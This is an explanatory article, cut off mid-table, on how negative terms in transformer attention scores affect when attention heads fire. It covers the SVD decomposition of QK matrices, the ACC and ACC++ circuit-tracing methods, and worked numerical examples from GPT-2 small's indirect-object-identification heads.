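# Negative terms in attention scores and how they decide when an attention head fires

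## How an attention head scores tokens, and what a negative term can do

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Attention heads copy information from some tokens to others. For each token, a head computes an attention score for that token and for each earlier one, then copies mostly from the tokens with the highest scores.

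An attention score is a sum, and some of its terms can be negative. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) broke these sums into their terms in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model on which much of this research began. They noticed that a few strongly negative terms seemed to matter for when a head does *not* attend. They suggested studying this in future work, but their method for tracing a head's inputs followed only the positive terms. Other researchers have since found negative terms in newer models. The limits on what a negative term can do follow from arithmetic that is much the same in every standard transformer.

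### From two vectors to one number

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position, then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block (an MLP) that handles each token separately. Each head and MLP reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact.

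Take one head, and one token whose vector it is about to update. That is the query token. The tokens the head may read from are the key tokens (some papers say destination and source). Write x for the residual vector of the query token and yⱼ for that of key token j. A learned matrix Q shrinks x to a query of 64 numbers, and a second one, K, shrinks yⱼ to a key of 64 numbers. The raw score is the dot product of the two:

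raw scoreⱼ = (Qx) · (Kyⱼ) = xᵀMyⱼ, where M = QᵀK

M is the QK matrix. The last form is bilinear, meaning that the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. This form is more useful for understanding a head because it expresses the score directly in terms of the two residual vectors. It would be an inefficient way to run a model, since M is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 64.

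Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, divided the raw score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of both are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and the authors suspected that large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to learn from. In GPT-2 small the divisor is √64 = 8. Write sⱼ for the scaled score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

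aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights on the query token and the tokens before it are positive and sum to 1. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

The head then multiplies each yⱼ by another matrix, the OV matrix, weights the results by aⱼ, and adds the total to the query token's residual stream. So the QK matrix determines which tokens the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stressed that researchers can study the two separately. Softmax never produces negative weights, so a standard head cannot subtract a token's content by giving it negative attention. The weights must also sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its attention somewhere, often on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

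### Multiplying out the score

Since x is a sum of parts, and so is yⱼ, the score multiplies out like any product of two brackets. With two parts on each side:

(x₁ + x₂)ᵀM(y₁ + y₂) = x₁ᵀMy₁ + x₁ᵀMy₂ + x₂ᵀMy₁ + x₂ᵀMy₂

Each term on the right is a positive or negative number, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Scores in real heads have far more terms. A head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (layers count from zero) comes after 96 other heads, 8 MLPs and the embedding, so each token has 105 parts. The score for a single pair of tokens therefore has 105 × 105, or about 11,000, terms.

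A term is negative when the query made from one part and the key made from the other point in opposing directions, even if neither part is negative in itself. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in a head that relates countries to cities in Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by Anthropic. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are mildly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to +1 (the same direction). After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average for those pairs is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. The head's weights therefore make the link between a country and its own city lower the attention score.

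The penalty affects where the head attends. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In this comparison, the foreign city stands out almost entirely because the penalty lowers the other cities' scores. The authors say they understand the head only partly, since the pattern is much less tidy on ordinary text.

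An attention score can be split into terms in more than one way. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each residual vector into features, which are directions that stand for a recognisable property such as "name of an aunt or uncle", plus a bias and a remainder that the features miss. Franco and Crovella split the QK matrix itself into 64 pieces. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, combined that method with a split by component. All these methods give the same total but different individual terms, so a +6 and a −5 under one method can be combined into a single +1 under another. The claim that a head has a strong negative term therefore depends on how the score is split, and it needs an experiment that removes the term and checks whether attention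 changes.

Real models add two complications. First, a normalisation step rescales the residual vector before it enters a head. Most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but this leaves a scaling factor that varies by token. Franco and Crovella multiply each part by its token's factor from that run. This keeps the sum correct for the run, but deleting a large part would also change the factor. Second, many newer models encode position by rotating the query and key through angles that depend on the tokens' positions (rotary position embedding), so M depends on the distance between the tokens. Franco and colleagues showed that one can move the rotation into the two residual vectors and keep a single M for each head.

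### What softmax cancels

Suppose a term adds the same amount c to the score of every key token. Then

exp(sⱼ + c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + c) = exp(c) exp(sⱼ) / (exp(c) Σₖ exp(sₖ)) = aⱼ

Adding the same constant c to every score changes no attention weight, whether c is −4 or −4,000, because the factor exp(c) divides out of the softmax. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that differences between scores fully determine attention.

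Actual models contain terms of this sort. Many heads add a fixed bias vector to the query and another to the key. Call them u and w. The raw score becomes

(Qx + u) · (Kyⱼ + w) = xᵀMyⱼ + (Qx)·w + u·(Kyⱼ) + u·w

Neither (Qx)·w nor u·w contains yⱼ, so both are the same for every key token and softmax removes them. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) drew the practical conclusion that one can always switch off the key bias w without consequence, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) likewise found it redundant. (With rotary positions this no longer holds. In the formula that Franco and colleagues give for such models, the term containing w depends on the distance between the two tokens, so it differs from one key token to the next.)

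The term u·(Kyⱼ) remains, and it raises or lowers the scores of certain key tokens regardless of the query token. Kamath and colleagues saw a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a bias on the query side interacted with general name features on the key side and gave some heads a constant tendency to attend to names.

Because of this cancellation, a list of terms can be misleading. The largest negative term may lower every token's score equally and so have no effect. Franco and colleagues therefore count a signal as important only if it raises a token's score relative to its competitors. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the terms their method gives for one key token do not explain why the head attended to it, because the reason may be negative terms that lowered the other tokens' scores. Their method computes those negative terms too, but at the time of writing they still had to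 find the important ones by hand.

### When a head fires

Franco and Crovella say that a head fires when it puts more than half of its attention weight on one key token. At most one key token can meet that condition for a given query token. From the softmax formula, aⱼ exceeds ½ exactly when exp(sⱼ) is larger than all the other exponentials put together. Taking logarithms:

the head fires on token j exactly when sⱼ > log Σₖ≠ⱼ exp(sₖ)

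The right-hand side is a threshold that depends on the other tokens' scores. It is at least as high as the highest of those scores, and it rises with the number of other tokens. If n other tokens all have score r, the threshold is r + log n, which is r + 2.9 for nineteen tokens and r + 6.9 for a thousand. If m is sⱼ minus the threshold, the attention weight on token j is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

A negative term on token j therefore lowers j's score towards or below the level needed for the head to fire on j, while a negative term on a rival token lowers that level and so helps the head fire on j.

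In an invented example with three key tokens, tokens A and B each get +6 because both are names and the head attends to names. A also has a term of −1, and B has a term of −5. The first token of the text scores 3. These are scaled scores, so in GPT-2 small the −5 would be −40 before scaling.

| Case | Scores: A, B, first token | Weights: A, B, first token | Head fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms as given | 5, 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | A |
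| B loses its −5 | 5, 6, 3 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | B |
| Further −4 on A and B | 1, −3, 3 | 0.12, 0.00, 0.88 | first token |
| Further −4 on all three | 1, −3, −1 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | A |

With all terms in place, B and the first token set the bar for A at log(e¹ + e³), about 3.13, and A clears it with a score of 5. Without B's −5, the bar rises to 6.05, above A's unchanged score, and the head fires on B instead. The −5 therefore decided between two tokens whose positive terms were equally strong. Any term on B more negative than about −1.15 would have kept the head on A.

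The extra −4 on both names leaves the gap between A's and B's scores unchanged, but it puts both so far below the first token that the head is in effect switched off. About −2 on both would have been enough to stop it from firing on A. Adding the same −4 to the scores of all three tokens would give the original weights again.

Adding 4 to the first token's score would have produced the same attention weights as subtracting 4 from each name's score, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether a head failed to fire because something lowered the names' scores or because something raised the first token's. The sign of a term is meaningful only when the score is split into contributions from parts of the residual stream. An absent part contributes zero, so a negative term is one whose removal would raise that token's score.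 To distinguish the two cases, we have to examine the individual terms or intervene on one of the parts.

### The test task

Much of the evidence comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of more than 100,000 prompts, and they traced most of that ability to 26 attention heads. Several kinds of head carry out the procedure they described, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The label 8.6 means layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero.

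- Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and so register the repetition.
- Previous-token heads, such as 4.11, attend to the token just before and record on each token what preceded it.
- Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and write a signal there that steers later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

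This account dates from 2022. Franco and colleagues have since found that head 9.9 receives markedly different signals depending on which of the two names comes first in the sentence.

### Four things called "negative"

In writing about attention, "negative", "inhibition" and "suppression" can refer to four different things, which are easy to confuse.

A negative term is a part of an attention score that lowers it. A token with a negative term can still get most of the attention weight. In the example, A has a term of −1 and gets 0.87 of the weight.

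A negative score is a total below zero, and it means little by itself. Subtracting 10 from every score in the first row of the table would lower A's score to −5 but leave its weight at 0.87. Tokens with negative scores do often get tiny weights, as in a case that Franco and Crovella plot for head 8.6, but this happens because some other token scores much higher.

An earlier component writes an inhibition signal into the residual stream so that a later head attends less to some token. That earlier component may itself attend strongly, as head 8.6 does to the second "John". The signal often appears as a negative term in the later head's score for the unwanted token, but it can also work by raising a competing token's score. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", Franco and colleagues report that head 8.6 suppresses "Jack" by writing a feature into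 "to" that matches "Kelly". Their software labelled this feature "second item in a parallel pair". A language model produced the label, and they call such labels suggestive.

Last, a head can have a negative output, meaning that it attends to a word and then lowers that word's probability. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and named them negative name movers. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. The subtraction happens in the OV matrix, after the head has chosen where to attend, so a head can have a high attention score and a strongly negative output for the same word.

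## One GPT-2 head's score split into 64 positive and negative terms

Franco and Crovella wanted to know which earlier heads cause a later head to attend where it does. Most earlier heads write something into the directions that a later head reads, so a full list of contributors explains little. They used the QK matrix to split the attention score so that a few terms account for most of it, and found that some of the large terms are negative.

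### Cutting the QK matrix into slices

The first step is to move the bias terms into the matrix. With a 1 appended to every residual vector, a 769-by-769 version of M gives the whole raw score, biases included, and its rank is still at most 64. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for breaking up a matrix, then rewrites M as a sum of 64 slices:

M = σ₀p₀r₀ᵀ + σ₁p₁r₁ᵀ + … + σ₆₃p₆₃r₆₃ᵀ

Slice k has a direction pₖ for the query token, a direction rₖ for the key token, and a singular value σₖ, which sets its strength and is never negative. All the pₖ are at right angles to one another, and so are all the rₖ. The raw score splits into 64 numbers to match:

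raw scoreⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (x·pₖ)(rₖ·yⱼ)

A term is negative when its two dot products have opposite signs. For a given query token, σₖ(x·pₖ) is the same for every key token, so each slice raises the scores of key tokens whose dot product has one sign and lowers the scores of those with the other.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives an example from head 9.6, one of the name movers. One of its slices averages +3.52 on names such as "Jerry" and −4.44 on action words such as "went" and "gave". So the same slice supplies a positive term for one pair of tokens and a negative term for another.

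Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, with 106 different names. They traced a head only where it fired, and they left out attention to the first token. That is reasonable for tracing what heads read, but it excludes heads that are effectively off, since those usually attend to the first token.

### Two scores from head 8.6

Franco and Crovella plot all 64 terms for head 8.6, one of the inhibition heads, in two examples, each using a single pair of tokens in a single prompt. In one plot the terms add up to 28.1, and the key token gets about 0.83 of the attention weight. In the other the total is negative and the weight is close to zero. They present both as typical. A few terms make up most of each total. Which terms these are depends on what the two tokens contain, not just on which slices have the largest singular values.

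The paper gives no scores for the competing tokens, but we can work out their combined strength from the softmax formula:

- The scaled score is 28.1 / 8, or about 3.5, and its exponential is about 33.5.
- If 33.5 is 83% of the sum of all the exponentials, the other tokens' exponentials sum to about 6.9.
- The threshold for firing is log 6.9, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a raw score of about 15.

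The token's score was therefore nearly 13 raw points above the threshold. One more term of −13 on that token would have stopped the head from firing on it. A single competing token could also have stopped it, but only with a raw score of about 26 to 28.

The figure of 6.9 also puts an upper limit on the competitors' average score. If the query token was the last in its prompt, there were 13 to 19 competitors, and their exponentials averaged between 0.36 and 0.53. The average of a set of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average, so the competitors' raw scores averaged about −5 or lower. That would put the winning token at least 33 raw points above the competitors' average. Positive terms in the winner's score, negative terms in the competitors' scores, or both could account for that gap. The plot covers only the winner's 64 terms, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

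Similarly, the plot with the negative total shows that strongly negative terms exist, but not whether they are specific to this key token. If the same slices lowered every key token's score by about the same amount, softmax would cancel their effect.

In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a measure of a slice's importance around this kind of cancellation. They multiply the singular value by the square root of two variances: how much tokens vary along the slice's query direction, and how much they vary along its key direction. A slice on which all tokens look alike scores near zero, however large its singular value. They then deleted low-scoring slices from seven trained models and measured the damage. In RoBERTa-base, discarding more than half of the average head's slices in the layers that the measure picked out barely affected how well the model answered questions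 about a passage, lowering F1 (an accuracy score out of 100) by 0.16 points. Deleting slices in the same number of other layers lowered it by up to 50 points.

The measure can miss important negative terms, because it also gives a low score to a slice on which all query tokens look alike, even if the key tokens differ. Such a slice could still lower the attention scores of certain key tokens, whatever the query token. A head that always tends to avoid verbs would use this kind of slice.

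### Why the noise rule leaves out negative terms

To trace a head's inputs, Franco and Crovella had to decide which of the 64 terms to follow. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and the rest as signal, reasoning that terms which cancel one another have little combined effect on the score. The signal then always consists of the largest positive terms, usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three.

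An invented head with eight slices shows what the rule does to a strong negative term.

| Terms | Total | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 6, 3, 2, −1, −4, −10 | 28 | 6, 3, 2, −1, −4, −10 | 20, 12 |
| The same without the −10 | 38 | 3, 2, −1, −4 | 20, 12, 6 |

The −10 changes the total by more than the 6 does, but the rule can never count it as signal. The 6 would be signal without the −10, but the rule puts it in the noise to help balance the −10. A short list of signal slices can therefore mean that only a few terms are large, or that strong negative terms have cancelled several fairly large positive ones.

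The rule as written also fails when the whole score is negative, because all 64 terms then sum to less than zero and so all count as noise. Yet the plot of head 8.6's negative score highlights a few slices that add up to roughly that score, and these must include negative terms. Franco and Crovella do not explain how they chose the slices, but they acknowledge that their way of separating signal from noise is imperfect and perhaps too permissive.

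For positive scores, the rule worked well enough to trace connections between heads. The trace started from the three name movers and measured how much each earlier head had written into the signal directions of each firing. With all 64 slices, the results were confusing because many heads seemed to matter. With only the signal slices, head 8.6 stood out as a source for the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, which agrees with the earlier work on the task.

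They then removed individual signals to check that the connections were real. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity usually above 0.999 between the residual vectors before and after. Still, almost every removal they tested weakened the model's preference for the right name, and adding the same signal a second time strengthened it. Head 9.6 was an exception. Removing signals only at that head's input lowered its attention scores, as expected, but strengthened the model's preference for the right name. A change in an attention score therefore does not always affect the answer in the expected direction.

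### Slices in use when a head fires and when it does not

Across the 256 prompts, each head tended to use the same slices whenever it fired. Franco and Crovella show this for four heads, and the number of slices fits what each head does:

- Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly uses a single slice. One direction seems to be enough to recognise that two tokens are neighbours.
- Head 8.6 regularly uses about six, the same ones that make up its score of 28.1.
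- Head 9.9, a name mover, uses a larger set. Twelve of its slices each appear in at least 100 firings, and the strength of a token's vector along their key directions separates names from other words.
- Head 3.0 detects repeated tokens and uses a broad range of slices, as one would expect of a head that has to compare two tokens in every respect.

In an appendix, they repeat the analysis for cases where the same heads do not fire. Each head again uses a small, consistent set of slices, but the set is entirely different from the one it uses when it fires. This is their most direct evidence that something specific happens when a head does not fire. They report that a very small number of slices account for the score, whereas we might expect small, scattered terms if the head failed to fire only because its usual positive terms were missing.

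That does not show that these slices keep the head from firing. Franco and Crovella do not give the signs of the terms, so some of the slices may raise the score, but not enough for the head to fire. A slice that recurs in every prompt could also reflect a constant offset, which softmax would remove. A comparison with the other key tokens in the same prompt would settle this, but the appendix does not include one.

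It is also unclear what "not firing" covers. In the published pseudocode, a head is not firing on a pair of tokens if the key token gets less than half of the attention weight. This can happen because the head is firing on another token or because it is not firing on anything, and the test does not distinguish between these cases. In the first case, negative terms would help the head choose between tokens. In the second, they might help switch the head off.

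Franco and Crovella also ran the model on ordinary text to see whether the short lists of slices were peculiar to IOI prompts. They used the first 21 tokens of each of the first 256 documents in a sample of The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The heads that fired on this text also used few slices, which suggests that short lists are common in GPT-2 small. But the check counted slices only when a head fired, using the rule that leaves out negative terms. It therefore doesn't show whether strong negative terms are common in ordinary text, or whether heads that aren't firing have their own set of slices there too.

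### The claim about balance

In a short paragraph of their limitations section, Franco and Crovella report observing that negative terms are "important for determining when an attention head does *not* fire". They add that a head's output generally appears to reflect a "balance between the few strongly positive terms and the few strongly negative terms". They suggest that studying this could improve understanding of control signals, which govern whether or where a head attends.

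The plots for head 8.6 and the slice sets for heads that are not firing are consistent with this. But the paper does not report how often a strong negative term is present when a head fails to fire, and it describes no experiment designed to remove such a term. The targeted ablations all removed positive signals. A control condition removed randomly chosen slices from outside the signal set. Some of these may have been negative, but the paper does not report them separately.

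A direct test would take a token that the head does not fire on, remove the slices that lower its score, and check whether the head then fires on it. The test would need to remove these slices for that token alone, and then for all key tokens together. If the head fired only in the first case, the negative terms would be real but shared across tokens, so they would not explain why the head does not fire on that one. Later tracing methods from the same group do take competing tokens into account, but they still search for signals that make a head attend.

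### Are slices the right units?

The claim also depends on each slice matching something the model represents, such as "this token is a name". If the slices do, a strong negative term means that some recognisable property of the two tokens lowers the attention score. If they don't, the term may be a by-product of the decomposition.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this first in a small artificial model whose features they could observe. The simplest version had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head had to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token another. After training, the head's strongest slice pointed along exactly those two features. In a larger version with 100 features and 20 pairs that mattered, all the features in those pairs lined up with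 slices. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also prove that a single pair must align exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if they are spread almost evenly.

The match was worse when the head had only four dimensions to recognise four pairs. Two pairs aligned almost perfectly, but the other two had a cosine similarity of just 0.24 with their slices. In the main experiments, all the pairs that mattered were ones that should *raise* the score. A pair that lowers it ought to also align, with one direction reversed, because a minus sign in front of a slice can move into either of its two directions.

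The features in real language models are unknown, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a consequence of alignment instead. If slices match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few slices should dominate the score. They found that in Pythia-160M, a small language model with many public training snapshots, the scores of heads involved in the IOI task became more concentrated in a few slices as training went on. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the slice directions without changing the singular values. It therefore depends on the particular directions, and a few large singular values are not enough to produce it.

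This analysis handles competing tokens better than the 2024 one because it splits the difference between a token's raw score and the average score of the other key tokens. Anything a slice adds equally to every key token's score cancels out, so a negative term means the slice lowered this token's score relative to the average of the others. The measure of concentration also uses absolute values, so negative terms count as much as positive ones.

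A second result, the number of slices needed to reconstruct the score, is less helpful on this point. According to the paper, one to four slices are typically enough in Pythia's IOI heads, and the number is small for most of the GPT-2 heads too. The number is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. This is equivalent to the 2024 noise rule, because the smallest set that reaches the total leaves behind the largest set that sums to zero or less. The count therefore has the same limitation, and strong negative terms can make it smaller.

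Ahmad and colleagues also tried to interpret the slices one by one, and found several apparently separate functions within head 9.6. Besides the slice that separates names from actions, one slice gives by far its highest value to the first token of the text, and another picks out names and often favours their first mention. In head 9.9, they found a slice that scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower, on average, than the first. The IOI task calls for this sort of penalty because the repeated name is the wrong answer.

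These effects are modest on their own. The 2.31 appears to be a raw score, which would make it 0.29 after division by 8. If two mentions were otherwise tied, that difference would split the attention between them roughly 57 to 43. Because the 2.31 is a difference between two averages, the slice could be contributing a positive term for both mentions, with a smaller one for the repeated mention. The head's choice between the two mentions would be the same either way, but we would need the separate averages to call the repeated mention's term negative.

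To find out which slices the model needs, Ahmad and colleagues trained a set of masks, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each slice. They applied similar masks to the OV matrices and the MLPs. For IOI, they could discard about 91% of all these directions and still get the original model's prediction 77% of the time. The mask for the slice that separates names from actions settled at 0.64, so the procedure kept much of that slice. These results support the view that a small number of directions produce most of the model's behavior on this task. They do not isolate the effect of any one slice or of its negative side, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not established the causal role of each direction. They tested only GPT-2 small.

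Franco and colleagues' later method found signals that mostly use a single slice direction. When they had a language model describe these signals, 63% passed a statistical test of interpretability in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

A negative term can also depend on an arbitrary choice of directions, because two slices with the same singular value do not have unique directions. Suppose both singular values are 1, the query token has coordinates (2, 1) along the two query directions, and the key token has coordinates (2, −3) along the two key directions. The slices contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × (−3) = −3, for a total of 1. Rotating both pairs of directions by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition of the matrix. At one such angle, the query token's coordinates become (√5, 0), and the contributions become 1 and 0. The negative term has disappeared,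 although the model has not changed. When two singular values are merely close, the directions are unique, but a tiny change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle. It is therefore safer to add together the terms of slices with nearly equal singular values before calling any one of them negative.

Some features may need several directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a property and look for the part of the head that responds to it. For each query they take two keys, one that matches the query on that property and one that does not, with everything else held equal. The average difference in how the two keys line up with the query shows which directions are involved and how many there are. In heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the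 head had room for all the properties. When it did not, the properties shared directions and the method could no longer separate them cleanly. In the more recent language models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they found small groups of directions for properties such as the category of a listed item.

When a property is spread over such a group, the sign of the group's total determines whether the property raises or lowers the score. One direction may contribute a large negative term while the property as a whole still raises the score. Lee and colleagues point out a limitation of the method, which is that a person decides in advance what counts as a property, and the model may divide things up differently.

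## Tracing which signals make a head fire when competing tokens are counted

The 64 terms that Franco and Crovella plotted for head 8.6 cannot fully explain why it fired, because they leave out the competing tokens' scores. The same group has since published two tracing methods that take those scores into account. Both can count a signal as a cause of firing even if it only lowers a competitor's score.

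### Relative attention

Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, sets out the problem. Given a head that attends to some key token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. The subspace consists of the directions of a few slices of the QK matrix.

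Softmax is the obstacle, because an attention weight is not a sum of separate contributions. ACC replaces the weight with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the others:

relative attentionⱼ = raw scoreⱼ − (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ raw scoreᵢ

Here n is the number of key tokens, including the query token. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so if every score is a sum of 64 slice terms, relative attention is also a sum of 64 terms. Each slice contributes its term for token j minus the average of its terms for the other tokens. A negative term on a competing token therefore contributes positively, because it lowers the average that we subtract.

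A token's relative attention is positive whenever its attention weight is above 1/n, the weight it would get if the head spread its attention evenly. For the weight to be that high, the exponential of the token's scaled score must exceed the average of the other tokens' exponentials, which is at least the exponential of their average scaled score. So if removing some contributions brings relative attention down to zero or below, the weight must fall to 1/n or less. This lets ACC show by arithmetic, without running the model again, that certain contributions caused the attention.

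To find those contributions, ACC takes the smallest set of slices whose terms add up to the total relative attention. It then measures how much each component wrote along those slices, and takes the smallest set of components whose contributions again add up to the total. Repeating this for the heads in that set traces a circuit back through the model for a single prompt. Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces are consistently small and that ACC's circuits match previously published circuits about as well as those from older methods do. ACC also revealed control signals behind attention sinks.

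Differences between scores can be expected to have fewer large terms than the scores themselves. A head's preference for one token over another must come from features on which the two tokens differ, whereas a single score can also contain many terms that both tokens share. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella confirmed this in their artificial model. A single slice supplied nearly all of the relative attention when the tokens contained just one of the feature pairs that the head had to recognise, but the contributions were much more evenly spread when the tokens contained none. In Pythia-160M, some of the largest contributions came from slices with the smallest singular values.

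### What the average hides

Suppose a head can attend to "Mary", "John" or the first token of the text, and four signals make up its scores. These scaled scores are invented.

| Signal | "Mary" | "John" | First token | Contribution to relative attention on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeated word | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Start of sentence | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared offset | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
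| Total | 1 | −3 | −3 | 4 |

The head puts 0.96 of its attention weight on "Mary". The repeated-word signal adds nothing to the score for "Mary", but it contributes the most to relative attention because it lowers the score for "John" by 6. If each signal had its own slice, ACC would select the repeated-word and name signals, the smallest set whose contributions (3 + 2) reach the total of 4.

Removing the repeated-word signal alone makes the head give 0.88 of its weight to "John" and only 0.12 to "Mary". Yet it leaves relative attention at 1, because the score for "Mary" is 1 and the average of its competitors' scores is 0. The score for "John" has risen to 3, but the other competitor's score of −3 cancels it in the average. A positive relative attention shows only that a token scores above the average of its competitors, and a head can fire on a token only if it scores above the strongest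 of them.

This gets worse in longer prompts. With 20 key tokens, a term of −6 on one competitor adds only 6/19, or about 0.3, to relative attention. It adds the same 0.3 whether that competitor would otherwise have received the most attention or almost none.

### ACC++: scoring signals by the attention weight

ACC++, which Franco and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the actual attention weight instead of relative attention. It also treats each combination of a component and a slice direction as a separate candidate signal. ACC chose slices and components separately, so a component counted for everything it had written in the chosen subspace, even if only one direction mattered. For a head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 105 components and 64 slices give 6,720 candidates on the query side and as many on the key side.

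For each candidate, ACC++ computes how much the candidate adds to each key token's score, giving a list of n numbers. The lists add up exactly to the head's raw scores. A query-side candidate is what one component wrote into the query token along one direction. A key-side candidate is what one component wrote into all the key tokens along one direction, and ACC++ removes it from all of them at once.

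The next step is to give each candidate a number for its effect on the attention weight. ACC++ uses Integrated Gradients, a standard method for dividing up the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. It starts with all scores at zero, where every key token has a weight of 1/n, and scales them up together to their real values. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the weight on the chosen token j is to the candidate. Write Cᵢₘ for what candidate i adds to the raw score of key token m, and aₘ(t) for the weight on token m when the scores are at a fraction t of their real values. In GPT-2 small, the result is

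attributionᵢ = (1/8) ∫₀¹ aⱼ(t) [Cᵢⱼ − Σₘ aₘ(t) Cᵢₘ] dt

The bracketed term is what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score minus a weighted average of what it adds to all the scores. At t = 0, the weights are equal and the term is the candidate's contribution to relative attention, up to a constant factor. As t grows, tokens with high scores get more weight. ACC++ therefore accounts for each competitor's strength, which ACC's plain average ignores. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score still gets zero.

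In the example, the attributions for "Mary" are 0.47 for the repeated-word signal, 0.32 for the name signal, −0.16 for the start-of-sentence signal and 0 for the shared offset. They add up to 0.63, the difference between the weight of 0.96 and the even share of 0.33.

Counting sensitivity along the whole path from zero keeps a signal from looking unimportant when it has almost completely suppressed a competitor. At the real scores, "John" has only about 0.02 of the weight, so a small change to the repeated-word signal would barely affect "Mary". Sensitivity at that point alone would give the signal just 0.10. The signal gets most of its 0.47 from earlier on the path, where "John" still competes strongly with "Mary".

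Finally, ACC++ removes candidate signals one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and recomputes the attention weight each time. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals are its explanation. In the example, removing the repeated-word signal cuts the weight on "Mary" from 0.96 to 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the search stops there, and the explanation is that single signal, whose only effect was to lower the score for "John".

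That explanation is correct but incomplete. Removing only the name signal would have cut the weight on "Mary" to 0.27, so the head's attention also depended on that signal. ACC++ finds one set of signals whose removal stops the head from attending to the token, but there may be others. The set is also not guaranteed to be the smallest, because ACC++ computes the attributions once and does not update them as it removes signals.

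The explanation does not include the start-of-sentence signal. This signal lowers the score for "Mary", so its attribution is negative and it comes last in the order of removal. Signals like this stay in place while ACC++ removes the ones that helped the head attend. ACC++ can therefore report a negative term on a competitor as a cause, but it normally omits a negative term on the attended token, as the 2024 method did.

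### The choice of threshold

Franco and colleagues set the threshold at k/n, where n is the number of key tokens, so it falls as n grows. They chose k by plotting n times the attention weight across all heads and tokens. In the models they studied, the curve bends somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5. They used 2.5 for English IOI prompts and 1.5 for a set of prompts in four languages, and say it is unclear how well this approach would work in other settings. A lower k gives larger circuits.

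This is a much looser standard than putting more than half of the weight on one token. With 16 key tokens and k = 2.5, a weight of 0.16 is enough, and a head could pass the threshold on as many as six tokens at once. At the start of a prompt, where there are only one or two key tokens, the threshold is above 1, so no attention weight can meet it.

### Circuit sizes and interventions

To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer, explains each attention head among them, and then does the same for the heads that sent the signals. This produces a graph whose nodes are components at particular tokens and whose edges are signals. Franco and colleagues compared the average number of edges under both methods on IOI, a pronoun task (choosing a pronoun that fits a name), and a greater-than task (completing a span of years with a later year).

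| Task | Model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
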